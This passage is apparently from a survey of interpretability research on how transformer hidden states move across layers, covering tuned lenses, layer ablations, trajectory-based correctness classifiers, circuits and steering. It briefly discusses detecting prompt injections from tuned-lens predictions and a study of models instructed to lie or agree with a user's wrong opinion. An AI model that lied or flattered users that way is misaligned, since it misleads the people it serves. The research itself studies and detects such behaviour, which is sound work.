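Iterative refinement is the idea that a network reaches a rough answer early and improves it a little at each later layer. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a version of it for residual networks. Let E(h) be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state h. A short step s changes this loss by about s·∇E(h), where ∇E(h) is the gradient of the loss. Adding up the changes over all layers gives

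E(h(L)) ≈ E(h(0)) + s(1)·∇E(h(0)) + ... + s(L)·∇E(h(L−1)).

Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do this is to make every step point against the gradient. In the image-recognition networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained, the steps did so on average at every block, most clearly in the later ones. In two of their four designs, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing those blocks made accuracy collapse. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations and later ones tend to refine them.

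In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. They joined the states of all tokens in a text into one vector of 8.4 million dimensions. At every layer, the cosine between the step and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, though 0.05 is far more than random vectors with that many dimensions would give.

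A cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25% of a step's squared length lies along the gradient. This share could hardly be large, because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which is not available to the model. Still, much of the step could be computation that does not immediately improve the prediction. A negative cosine can also occur without refinement. In the imagined network whose layers perform unrelated tasks, each task might supply separate evidence about the next token. Every step would then lower the loss without any layer improving on the work of an earlier one.

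### Reading a prediction from every layer

The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state:

logit lens prediction = softmax(Norm(h(l)) · W).

This shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second token's probability is 20% at the embedding, then 65%, 40% and finally 57%.

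The logit lens works reasonably well in GPT-2, where the predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one, but it fails in several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token itself. When they gave GPT-Neo-2.7B a passage about the transformer architecture, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

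Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the state through an affine map called a translator:

tuned lens prediction = softmax(Norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l)) · W).

The lens has a separate matrix A(l) and vector b(l) for each layer, fitted to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In one example, Pythia 12B processes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "It was the best of times", the lens predicts the following words with great confidence from early layers on, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has partly memorised the text.

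A fitted lens might rely on features that the model does not use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each of them from the model's states. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Why fitted translators make progress look smooth

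Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens's predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one, with a smaller average error at each successive layer. Part of this smoothness comes from the translators. Suppose that the three layers in the two-dimensional example add the same steps to every token. The lens can then learn

b(0) = (2, 4), b(1) = (2, 2), b(2) = (0, 2),

which are the sums of the steps still to come. It would predict 57% for the second token at every layer, even at the embedding. The swings that the logit lens shows would vanish, although the state still follows the same staircase.

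The matrix A(l) can hide even more, because it can undo any invertible linear change to a layer's states. In the imagined network that applies a new random rotation after each layer, successive states are nearly perpendicular, yet the best tuned lens would give the same predictions as it would without the rotations. Predictions that change smoothly across layers are therefore not evidence that the states move smoothly.

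Applying one layer's translator to another layer is a better test, and the rotated network would fail it. In Pythia 12B, translators usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy, so neighbouring layers do seem to use similar coordinates. But a random walk might also pass this test, since its successive states are close together too.

Convergence toward the final prediction should also be compared with a random baseline. In a random walk of 32 equal steps from the origin, the state after l steps has a cosine similarity of √(l/32) with the last state. That is 0.50 after 8 steps, 0.71 after 16 and 0.87 after 24. Predictions from these states would steadily approach the final prediction, even though no step corrects an earlier one.

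### Refining or computing anew

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that suit the context. They call this "Guess-then-Refine" and interpret the common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has much contextual information.

That interpretation needs a control. Even if a layer's states contained no information about the next token, a well-fitted translator would still predict common tokens, because overall token frequency would then be the best basis for a prediction. The guess could therefore come from the lens. Gupta and colleagues found that when a factual answer has several tokens, the first requires more layers than the rest, which is harder to explain this way.

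In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected later computations and the output much less than skipping one in the first half. On multi-step reasoning questions, they found no evidence that the models used extra depth to combine intermediate results. When they compared smaller and larger models, layers at the same relative depth matched each other best. They conclude that deeper models spread the same kinds of computation over more layers and make finer adjustments to the residual stream.

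Small adjustments fit the idea of refinement, but the skipping result fits it less well. If layer 25 corrected layer 24's output, then skipping layer 24 should considerably change what layer 25 produces. In the second half of the network, skipping a layer changes later layers' outputs only weakly, which suggests that late layers mostly make separate contributions to the sum, much like the layers that perform unrelated tasks.

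### Removing and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in language models without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. From these and other experiments on eight models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- The first layers combine information from nearby tokens.
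- The next layers build up features specific to the task and the things the text mentions.
- Around the middle, the states begin to align with the output vocabulary.
- The last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that have become noise.

Belrose and colleagues removed Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers one at a time. Removing the first layer greatly increased the prediction error, while removing any other hardly raised it.

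We should expect some of this tolerance from any long sum. Removing one step from a random walk of 32 equal steps turns the last state by only about 10°. The first layer is an exception. In a random walk, its step would matter no more than any other, but later layers evidently depend on what it adds.

Tolerance of swapping is more relevant to whether order matters. Let f and g be the functions that two neighbouring layers add to a state h. The results in the two possible orders are

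h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) and h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

If two layers add f(h) and g(h) to a hidden state h, applying f first gives a result that differs from applying g first by about J_g·f(h) − J_f·g(h) for small steps, where J_f and J_g are the Jacobians of f and g. The difference is small if neither layer responds to what the other adds. It is also zero if f and g are the same function, as they would be if both layers made the same refinement. Tolerance of swapping therefore doesn't show whether layers repeat one refinement or act independently.

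It does suggest that the exact order of neighbouring layers is often unimportant to the model. A measure that depends on this order, such as the turning angle, may then describe something close to arbitrary. The order over longer distances could still be essential. Reversing a 32-layer network would take 496 swaps of neighbours, so we can infer little about large reorderings from the effect of a single swap. A classifier that receives states from the unmodified model could also benefit from their order, even if the model would work nearly as well with some layers swapped.

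### Detecting prompt injections from predictions

In an early comparison between a path and a single layer, Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions meant to override the original ones. For nine multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the probability the tuned lens assigned to each answer at each layer of Pythia 12B, and used standard outlier detectors to flag unusual patterns. The baseline detector used only the state at the middle layer.

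The path did better than the single-layer baseline on one task, scoring 0.81 against 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse on two tasks and about equally well on the other six. The comparison was uneven because the path included only a few numbers from every layer, while the baseline included all the coordinates of one layer. Neither outlier detector relied on the order of the layers. One of them uses distances between lists of numbers, which stay the same if every list is reordered in the same way.

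### A classifier for whole paths

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument that paths contain information single layers lack, in *Truth as a Trajectory*. They append a candidate answer to a question, run the text through an unmodified model and record every token's step at every layer. They then put all of the first token's steps in a sequence, followed by all of the second's, and so on, so the sequence combines depth paths with a generation path. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one vector at a time while keeping a running summary, uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

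Damirchi and colleagues use steps because subtracting one layer from another cancels anything that stays the same between them. They hope this removes information about the particular words, which a classifier might otherwise exploit without learning anything general about correctness.

They first tried simpler measures, including the length of the steps, changes in that length, the total length of the path and the cosine between successive steps. On four benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, step length worked best, but no measure was consistently reliable, even though the analysis made use of the correct answers. The turning angle, which Pandey and colleagues proposed as a measure of computation, is thus no general guide to correctness. (Damirchi and colleagues define one form of curvature as the cosine between steps and describe high values as abrupt turns, but a high cosine means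 the opposite.)

In the main test, the LSTM was trained on one benchmark and tested on others. The benchmarks cover science questions, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and story endings. The baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a single layer's states. It received only the middle-layer state of the answer's last token.

In Damirchi and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM's average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks was between 0.8 and 11.7 points higher than the probe's, depending on the training benchmark. The probe still won in 26 of the 64 transfers from one benchmark to another, once by 16 points. These results don't support the paper's claim that the LSTM falls only marginally short in the few cases where the probe wins.

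Almost 90% of the LSTM's total advantage comes from two test benchmarks, BoolQ and Story Cloze. On the other seven, its average advantage is 0.8 points. The BoolQ results are also odd. An LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was right 96.9% of the time on BoolQ, whereas one trained on BoolQ itself was right only 85.1% of the time.

The tested variants are more informative than the comparison with the probe. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on unfamiliar benchmarks for three training benchmarks.

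| Classifier and input | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, one layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| LSTM, all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| LSTM, all layers, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| The same with states instead of steps | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Unordered set of steps | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

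An LSTM that read all tokens at a single layer did no better than the probe, so a more powerful classifier with more tokens was not enough to improve accuracy. An LSTM that read only the last token's path across layers gained three to five points. This is good evidence that several layers are more useful than one.

The case for steps is weaker. States gave better results than steps after training on ARC-Challenge, slightly better results after ARC-Easy, and much worse results after OpenBookQA. In a separate test on detecting toxic text, steps transferred better than states in three of four models.

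The classifier in the last row is the closest anyone has come to testing whether the order of the steps matters. It applies the same small network to every step and bases its decision on the average output, so it ignores their order. It was more accurate than the probe but four to six points less accurate than the full LSTM. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the order of the steps carries part of the signal.

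The test changes more than the order, though. Averaging also removes any record of which layer and which token a step came from, so the LSTM might win simply by treating early and late layers differently. The choice of steps makes matters worse. If the small network were linear, the average over a token's steps would depend only on

(h(L) − h(0)) / L,

which contains nothing about the route between the two ends. A nonlinear network can recover more than that, but steps are a poor choice for a classifier that averages. After training on ARC-Challenge, it was also much less accurate than the LSTM on ARC-Challenge itself (68.7% against 82.2%), so it may just be a weaker classifier. The comparisons after training on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are more convincing, because there the two were about equally accurate on the training benchmark.

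### Adding location to motion

A second study, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), argues that steps alone are insufficient because the meaning of a change may depend on the state in which it occurs. It keeps the LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues as a motion reader and adds two readers of location. Both use states from six of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, scaled to length 1:

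- The region reader takes the answer's last token, compresses its states from the six layers and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 learned reference points.
- The direction reader compresses the states of all the answer's tokens at the six layers, but keeps the result as continuous numbers.

A final network combines the outputs of the three readers into a score. A question counts as answered correctly only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

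In principle, the steps leave out very little information. Adding up a token's steps to a given layer gives its state at that layer minus its starting state, which depends mainly on the token itself. If location helps a great deal, the LSTM must be failing to do this addition well, and the benefit would come from presenting the same information in a more usable form.

Location helped a great deal. The table shows average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks after training on one of three training benchmarks. The study's probe used the layer that worked best on held-out questions from the training benchmark.

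| Model | Linear probe | Motion | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

The combined detector also did best on tests of factual accuracy, although it was trained only on reasoning questions. The middle column is more relevant to whether paths carry information that single layers lack. With a well-chosen layer, the probe matched the motion reader in one of the larger models and beat it in the other.

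The Story Cloze results show how much the baseline matters. The probe's accuracy on this benchmark was between 57% and 78% in Damirchi and colleagues' results, but between 83% and 91% in the later study. The motion reader's lead, averaged across six training benchmarks, shrank to 2.5 points in the later study. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the motion reader scored 62.2% in that study, compared with 82.2% in the original paper. The two papers may calculate accuracy differently, so it is safer to compare figures within a paper than between the two.

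The study adds two location readers, region and direction, to the motion reader, first separately and then together. Trained on ARC-Challenge, the detector averaged 63.1% accuracy over the eight benchmarks with motion alone, 72.1% with region added, 74.2% with direction added and 75.3% with both. The comparison lacks an obvious case, a detector trained on location without motion.

A variant that gives each of the three readers its own score nearly fills this gap. Each reader can be tested separately, though all three still train together.

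| Test benchmark | Motion | Direction | Region | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze | 81.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert (factual completions) | 40.3 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC (checking claims against evidence) | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 |

The direction reader has a fixed place in its input for each of the six layers, and its design treats neighbouring layers the same as distant ones. With about 38,000 parameters, it beat the ordered LSTM, which has 4.7 million, by 13 to 29 points on three of the four benchmarks. Motion was better on VitaminC, and on every benchmark it found some correct answers that the other two missed, so it has some value. These results come from one training benchmark and one run, and FACTOR-expert has only 236 questions. Even so, they count against the idea that the order of the steps is the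 main source of information about correctness.

The study also varied which layers the location readers used. Six layers from the middle third averaged 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for six from the first third, 69.5% for six from the last third, and 74.0% for all 32 layers. Choosing the right layers therefore mattered more for reasoning questions than covering the whole path, but the factual tests benefited from including every layer.

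### How evenly matched the comparisons were

A classifier can do better with a path than with a single layer because it has more parameters, more layers or more text. None of these advantages depends on the order of the layers.

| Comparison | Similar capacity | Same layers | Same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original motion LSTM and linear probe | No | No | No |
| LSTM on last token's path and LSTM on one layer | Yes | No | No |
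| LSTM and unordered set of steps | Different type of classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Motion with and without location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction reader and motion reader | No, direction is far smaller | No, 6 against 32 | No, answer against full text |

The mismatch in size is largest in the comparison that attracts the most attention, between a linear probe and an LSTM. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has about 4,100 parameters and the LSTM has more than a thousand times as many. The later study did test capacity when it compared detectors with and without location, but nobody tested a similar increase for the probe. Increasing the motion reader to 25.7 million parameters hardly helped, and it remained ten points behind a combined detector with 5.1 million.

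Text length is another possible shortcut. Candidate answers to a question share the same prompt but differ in length, and an LSTM that processes every token can in effect count them. The later study excluded two benchmarks on which always choosing the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time. On the benchmarks it kept, this rule scored below chance, but choosing the longest answer might still work. On Story Cloze, where each story has two possible endings, the shorter one was right 39% of the time, so choosing the longer one could be right up to 61% of the time.

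### The same reader with the layers unordered

A test of whether layer order matters would have to change only the order and keep the classifier, layers, tokens and number of parameters the same. For example, one could train the LSTM on the last token's states from all layers, then train an identical LSTM on the same states in a new random order for each answer, so that it could not use their order. If the second LSTM did as well on unfamiliar benchmarks, the advantage of paths would come from having several layers rather than from their order.

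If it did worse, the first LSTM might be benefiting from the sequence of changes, or only from information about which layer each state came from. A third LSTM could separate these explanations. It would receive the layers in a scrambled order that is the same for every answer, in both training and testing, so it could learn which position holds which layer even though neighbouring layers are no longer next to each other. If the true order clearly outperformed this fixed scramble, that would be evidence that the sequence of changes itself helps, at least for a classifier of this type. Neither study made this comparison.

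## How paths relate to circuits, features and representation learning

Circuit analysis explains a model's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it. Path analysis follows the total that those parts add to the residual stream, without separating their individual contributions.

### The parts of a step

Csordás and colleagues measure a layer's contribution as its attention output plus its MLP output, which together are exactly the step. The attention output is a sum over heads, and the MLP output is a sum over units:

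a(1)·c(1) + a(2)·c(2) + ... + a(m)·c(m),

where m is the number of units in the MLP's wide inner layer, c(u) is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and a(u) is the strength of unit u's response to the current token. A depth path keeps only the total.

A token's score can be divided in the same way. Let w be the token's column in the output matrix, minus the average column and adjusted for the final normalisation. Unit u then adds a(u)·(c(u)·w) to the token's score.

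*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) used this sum to count the components behind single predictions, where a component is one MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. The main model has the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small. Its components' contributions largely cancel, and those that lower the predicted token's score add up to about twenty times the net total. The usual count, which adds up contributions regardless of sign, gives thousands of components per prediction. When Oskin divided by the net total instead, 53 components accounted for 90% of the score.

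The smaller figure depends on that choice. The components outside the 53 include positive and negative contributions that are far larger than the net total but happen to nearly cancel. An intervention gives better evidence that few components matter. Oskin kept eight components at the position that makes the prediction, set all others there to zero and let the eight recompute. The model still produced the same token. Eight random components never did this in 115 predictions. Across twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, between two and sixteen components were enough. However, the full network still ran on the earlier tokens, so these components did not produce the prediction on their own.

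Deleting nearly every component at a position changes nearly every step of its path. If the prediction stays the same, most of the path's shape was unnecessary for choosing that token. Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the state it receives, whatever the model is about to predict. Lengths and turning angles therefore mostly reflect computation that isn't specific to the prediction, and a circuit of eight components could hardly affect them.

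### Two circuits, one path

Even a complete record of the path may not identify the mechanism that produced it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both circuits in the table produce the path (1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4) if we ignore normalisation inside the layers. Here x and y are the two coordinates of the state that enters a layer.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds | (0, 2x) | (0, 2x) |
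| Layer 2 adds | (y, 0) | (2x, 0) |
| Layer 3 adds | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Last state | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Last state if layer 1 adds nothing | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Second token's probability, intact | 57% | 57% |
| Second token's probability if layer 1 adds nothing | 65% | 40% |

In circuit A, layer 2 uses layer 1's output, while in circuit B it uses the embedding and would do the same without layer 1. Removing layer 1's output raises the second token's probability in one circuit and lowers it in the other.

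Examining more paths may not distinguish the two circuits. Any token whose embedding has a second coordinate of zero follows the same path in both, because y then equals 2x after layer 1. Splitting the steps among components doesn't distinguish them either, since the circuits differ only in what layer 2 reads, and each layer writes the same vector in both.

Oskin's method addresses this by tracing a unit's input to earlier components. The state that enters a unit is the sum of those components' outputs, so one can calculate how much each component contributes to the unit's response. About a dozen earlier components typically supply 90% of a unit's net input. The calculation would trace layer 2's input to layer 1 in circuit A and to the embedding in circuit B. A component account therefore adds information about how steps are connected, which the steps themselves do not contain.

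### Following a feature across layers

Researchers often describe a component's role in terms of features, which are properties that a model represents as directions in the stream. One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a state into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder has a dictionary of directions, one for each number, and rebuilds the state by multiplying each number by its direction and adding up the results.

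Researchers can follow a feature across layers by training a separate dictionary at each layer and matching directions that have high cosine similarity. Or they can train a single cross-layer dictionary, in which a feature has one strength but a separate direction at each layer. The cross-layer dictionary can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. But it assumes that these directions belong to the same feature, so it cannot by itself show that the model uses them for the same purpose.

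Matches between dictionary directions can also be misleading. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. By the usual test, 98% of the dictionary directions had a match in another copy. Yet a dictionary from one copy reconstructed another copy's states worse than always predicting their average would. After McCann applied a single rotation to the states, reconstruction was nearly as good as in the original copy.

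The findings are hard to reconcile, because McCann also reports that the rotation is indistinguishable from a random one. A random rotation of 512 dimensions should leave even the best matches with cosines of around 0.2, but the reported average is above 0.9. The reconstruction test is still the stricter one, and researchers could also apply it between layers. Layers of one model share a coordinate system, so their dictionaries may not fail as badly as those of separately trained models.

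A concept's direction can change considerably with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models, identifying the range of layers in which the model comes to distinguish each concept and comparing the concept's direction at the start and end of that range. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73°, and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. Henry concludes that a probe trained inside this range finds a direction that has not yet settled.

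Later layers can change a concept's direction by adding to it, without rotating anything. Suppose a concept starts with a direction of length 1 and later layers add a perpendicular vector that also depends on the concept. If that vector is 3.4 times as long, the cosine between the first and last directions is about 0.28. The original direction is still fully present, so a component that read it at an early layer could still read it at a late one.

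### When a model is told to lie

The same ambiguity affects a study of factual statements. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed models either to answer honestly or to lie about whether statements were true. For each instruction, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two resulting directions were nearly parallel once the model had separated true from false. In later layers, the angle between them grew past 90 degrees until they were nearly opposite.

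The effect held across 156 ways of asking for lies. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion or describe an object's position from another person's point of view. Yang and colleagues describe two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

Addition could produce the whole pattern without any transformation of the fact. Let u be a direction for whether the statement is true, and w a perpendicular direction for whether the model will answer "True". Suppose the states for true and false statements differ by a along u and by b along w. The two measured directions are then

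honest: a·u + b·w
lying: a·u − b·w

because a lie reverses the answer but not the fact. Their cosine is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

Before the model prepares an answer, b is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when b equals a and to −0.8 when b is three times a, even though u has not changed. Training a single truth classifier on both conditions together could distinguish this from a real transformation. The classifier should still work in the late layers if the model has kept its representation of truth and only added an answer.

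Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. A few heads from the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answer. As they replaced more of these heads, the answer and the angle changed together, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude only that the turn and the lie have some common cause, not that the turn causes the lie. Heads that write the reversed answer would be such a cause.

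They then followed individual prompts and found that the paths of an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed attempt to lie began close together and started to separate at around layer 9. One of the plot's axes is the average difference between honest and lying runs, so some separation along it is inevitable, and the layer where the separation starts is more informative.

### Measuring rotation between layers

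In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) directly tested whether a model turns earlier content into its prediction or writes the prediction afresh. The last layer's state would be the same in either case, so telling them apart requires the path across several layers.

The test uses a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Put the states of many tokens at one layer in the rows of a matrix X, put the same tokens' states at a later layer in Y, and subtract the average from each. The method finds the rotation R (reflections also count) that makes

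‖XR − Y‖

as small as possible. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ and is R = UVᵀ. When Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, the method recovered it perfectly.

Oskin trained nine 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, of which five were usable. On a scale where 1 means a pure rotation, the best rotation scored 0.38 between layers 8 and 11, where most predictions form, and 0.33 between layers 1 and 6. The states also grew by factors of 1.74 and 1.59, which a rotation cannot cause. Oskin concludes that the model adds its prediction late.

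The scores may overstate the amount of rotation. If they measure the error relative to the variance of the later states, as an R² usually does, independent random steps would also get a positive score. For such steps, the best-fitting R would be no rotation, and the score would be 1 divided by the squared growth in length. This gives 0.33 for the late layers and 0.40 for the early ones, close to the scores Oskin measured.

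Oskin estimated a rotation from about 250,000 token states and applied it to a separate set of concept directions. The rotation predicted those directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they don't change. The directions turned by about 29° per layer. Concepts can therefore turn together even though rotation describes individual states poorly, because a state also contains much that is specific to its token and context.

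This shared turn needn't be something the model has learned. If A is the best linear map from a state to what the layer adds, the turn depends on how far A is from symmetric. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric share of A was between 0.675 and 0.687, and a random matrix gives 0.706. An untrained network might therefore turn its concepts too. (A is not the average Jacobian, the kind of matrix in which Fernando and Guitchounts found low self-alignment in early layers. In Oskin's models the two had a cosine of only 0.44.)

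Oskin cites an earlier use of the method on larger models, Bhattacharya and Kolli's *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (2026), which applied it to six instruction-tuned models that wrote code or translated text. Hidden states typically moved furthest, relative to their length, in early and late layers and least in the middle third. The size of the fitted rotation hardly changed with depth, while the part of the change that no rotation could explain was largest at the last transition. For a given model, these measurements varied with depth in nearly the same way across different inputs.

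A constant amount of rotation may be an artefact. In d dimensions, a rotation that turns everything by an angle θ differs from no rotation by √(2d(1 − cos θ)), and a random rotation differs by about √(2d). In Oskin's models, which have 768 dimensions, these differences are 13.9 for a 29° rotation and 39 for a random one. Oskin reports that Bhattacharya and Kolli warn that their values may lie near the random level. This can happen when the states vary in too few directions, because the data then leave much of the rotation R undetermined. Bhattacharya and Kolli present their results as descriptions of geometry and make no causal claims.

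Other researchers remove rotation before they compare layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) rotates every layer's states to match a chosen layer, then follows a logical state through depth. Its reasoning is that a rotation changes only the view of a problem, like turning a whole Rubik's cube without twisting its faces. But a rotation can also change the answer, by moving a fact from a direction that later heads don't read to one they do.

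Another drawback of aligning layers in pairs is that the separate rotations may not combine into one coordinate system. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) instead aligns all layers to a common template, then compares a single rule for the movement from layer to layer with a separate rule for each layer. If the single rule predicted equally well, this would support a law of motion, but a weaker one than a single matrix for the raw states, because the rule would still need a separately fitted rotation at every layer.

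### What a direction away from the output does

The output matrix in Oskin's models provides a fixed reference that pairwise comparisons of layers lack. When Oskin converted each attention output into token scores, those scores were at an angle of 75° to 96° to the model's final scores at every layer. Nearly perpendicular vectors are expected in a space with 50,257 dimensions, so the angles alone do not show that the separation serves a purpose.

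An intervention gives stronger evidence. Oskin rotated the values that attention averages by 10° towards the output directions, which raised the prediction error 64 times as much as an equally large rotation in a random direction. When Oskin used each token's own rotated value instead of an average across tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin infers that attention mixes information in directions the output matrix filters out, so the mixing doesn't blur the prediction. At 40° the ratio was 16, because a rotation that large raises the error in any direction.

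Oskin also compares the sum of the layers' outputs with a random walk. The parts that support the answer add up, while the parts that support other tokens cancel, leaving a sum only 0.18 times as long as it would be if their directions were independent. Whether this is a clear departure from a random walk depends on how one defines the answer's direction. If it is the direction of the final scores, the other parts must cancel, because a sum has no component perpendicular to itself.

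### Belief states and the case for snapshots

The strongest case for the snapshot view comes from models trained on artificial data, where a theory predicts how the states of different inputs should be arranged. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated the data with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens holds a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting token x and moving between each pair of hidden states, the next belief is

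η′ = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x)).

Their simplest example repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle gives each of the three hidden states a probability of 1/3. After the observer sees the tokens 1 and 0, only two states remain possible, each with a probability of 1/2. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the predictions for the token after that differ. If the next token is 0, the following one is certain to be 1 when the observer has already seen 1 and 0, but has only a 2/3 probability of being 1 when all three states were equally likely.

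Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal beliefs about which hidden state the process is in form a fractal inside a triangle. An affine map from the transformer's 64-dimensional last-layer states to these beliefs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on only 20% of the inputs still reproduced it for most of them. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

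The theory predicts how different inputs relate to one another at a single layer, and this prediction is far more detailed than any that researchers have derived for the shape of a path across layers. The theory doesn't require a particular path, so even a random walk through the earlier layers would be consistent with it, as long as the last states had the right arrangement.

The second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next token. Shai and colleagues found the arrangement of these beliefs when they joined the states from all layers into one vector, but not at any single layer. Distances between the fitted beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

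This is evidence for using several layers, but not for their order, because the map would fit equally well if the layers were joined in a different order in the long vector. It is also a weaker test than the fractal. In a space with more than 35 dimensions, an affine map can generally send 36 points to any positions, so the fit may show only that the joined layers keep the 36 beliefs apart. One could test this by randomly shuffling which position belongs to which belief and refitting the map.

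The results also don't show how the transformer updates its beliefs, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Ideal prediction therefore doesn't require this geometry, even though training happens to produce it. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them.

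### Useful layers and the number of dimensions

Researchers who study snapshots have to choose a layer, and the best choice depends on what they want to know. In RRXOR, for example, a distinction that doesn't affect the next token can disappear before the output, even though the model needs it for later tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a study of language models in which states at intermediate layers predicted distant tokens best. Middle layers were also the most useful for judging reasoning in the study of reasoning errors discussed earlier.

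The number of dimensions also varies with depth, but the pattern differs between studies. In Oskin's five usable models, the participation ratio dropped to about ten in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) instead found an effective rank that expands, stabilises and then becomes concentrated in eight language models of different sizes. They fit a map from each layer's states to the next token and tracked the directions the map relies on most. Both results can be right, because these directions carry predictive information, whereas the participation ratio counts all variation.

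The number of effective dimensions in a layer's states is a poor measure of the layer's quality, because it can change without affecting ordinary benchmarks or be a symptom of failed training. When Oskin trained models to point every layer's state towards the final prediction, the number in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and scores on two language benchmarks stayed in their normal range. In *Through the Looking Glass*, three failed training runs had between 30 and 46 dimensions in their early layers, compared with about 100 in the successful runs.

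### Steering with a model of the path

A description of how hidden states move across layers should help someone who wants to redirect them. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested this idea in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Activation steering adds vectors to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Most methods choose the vector for each layer separately, but Skifstad and colleagues also account for how later layers will change it.

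They first compute the average path of the last token for prompts with the desired property, such as harmless text. Near this path, they approximate the movement of a small deviation e by

e(l+1) ≈ A(l)·e(l) + p(l),

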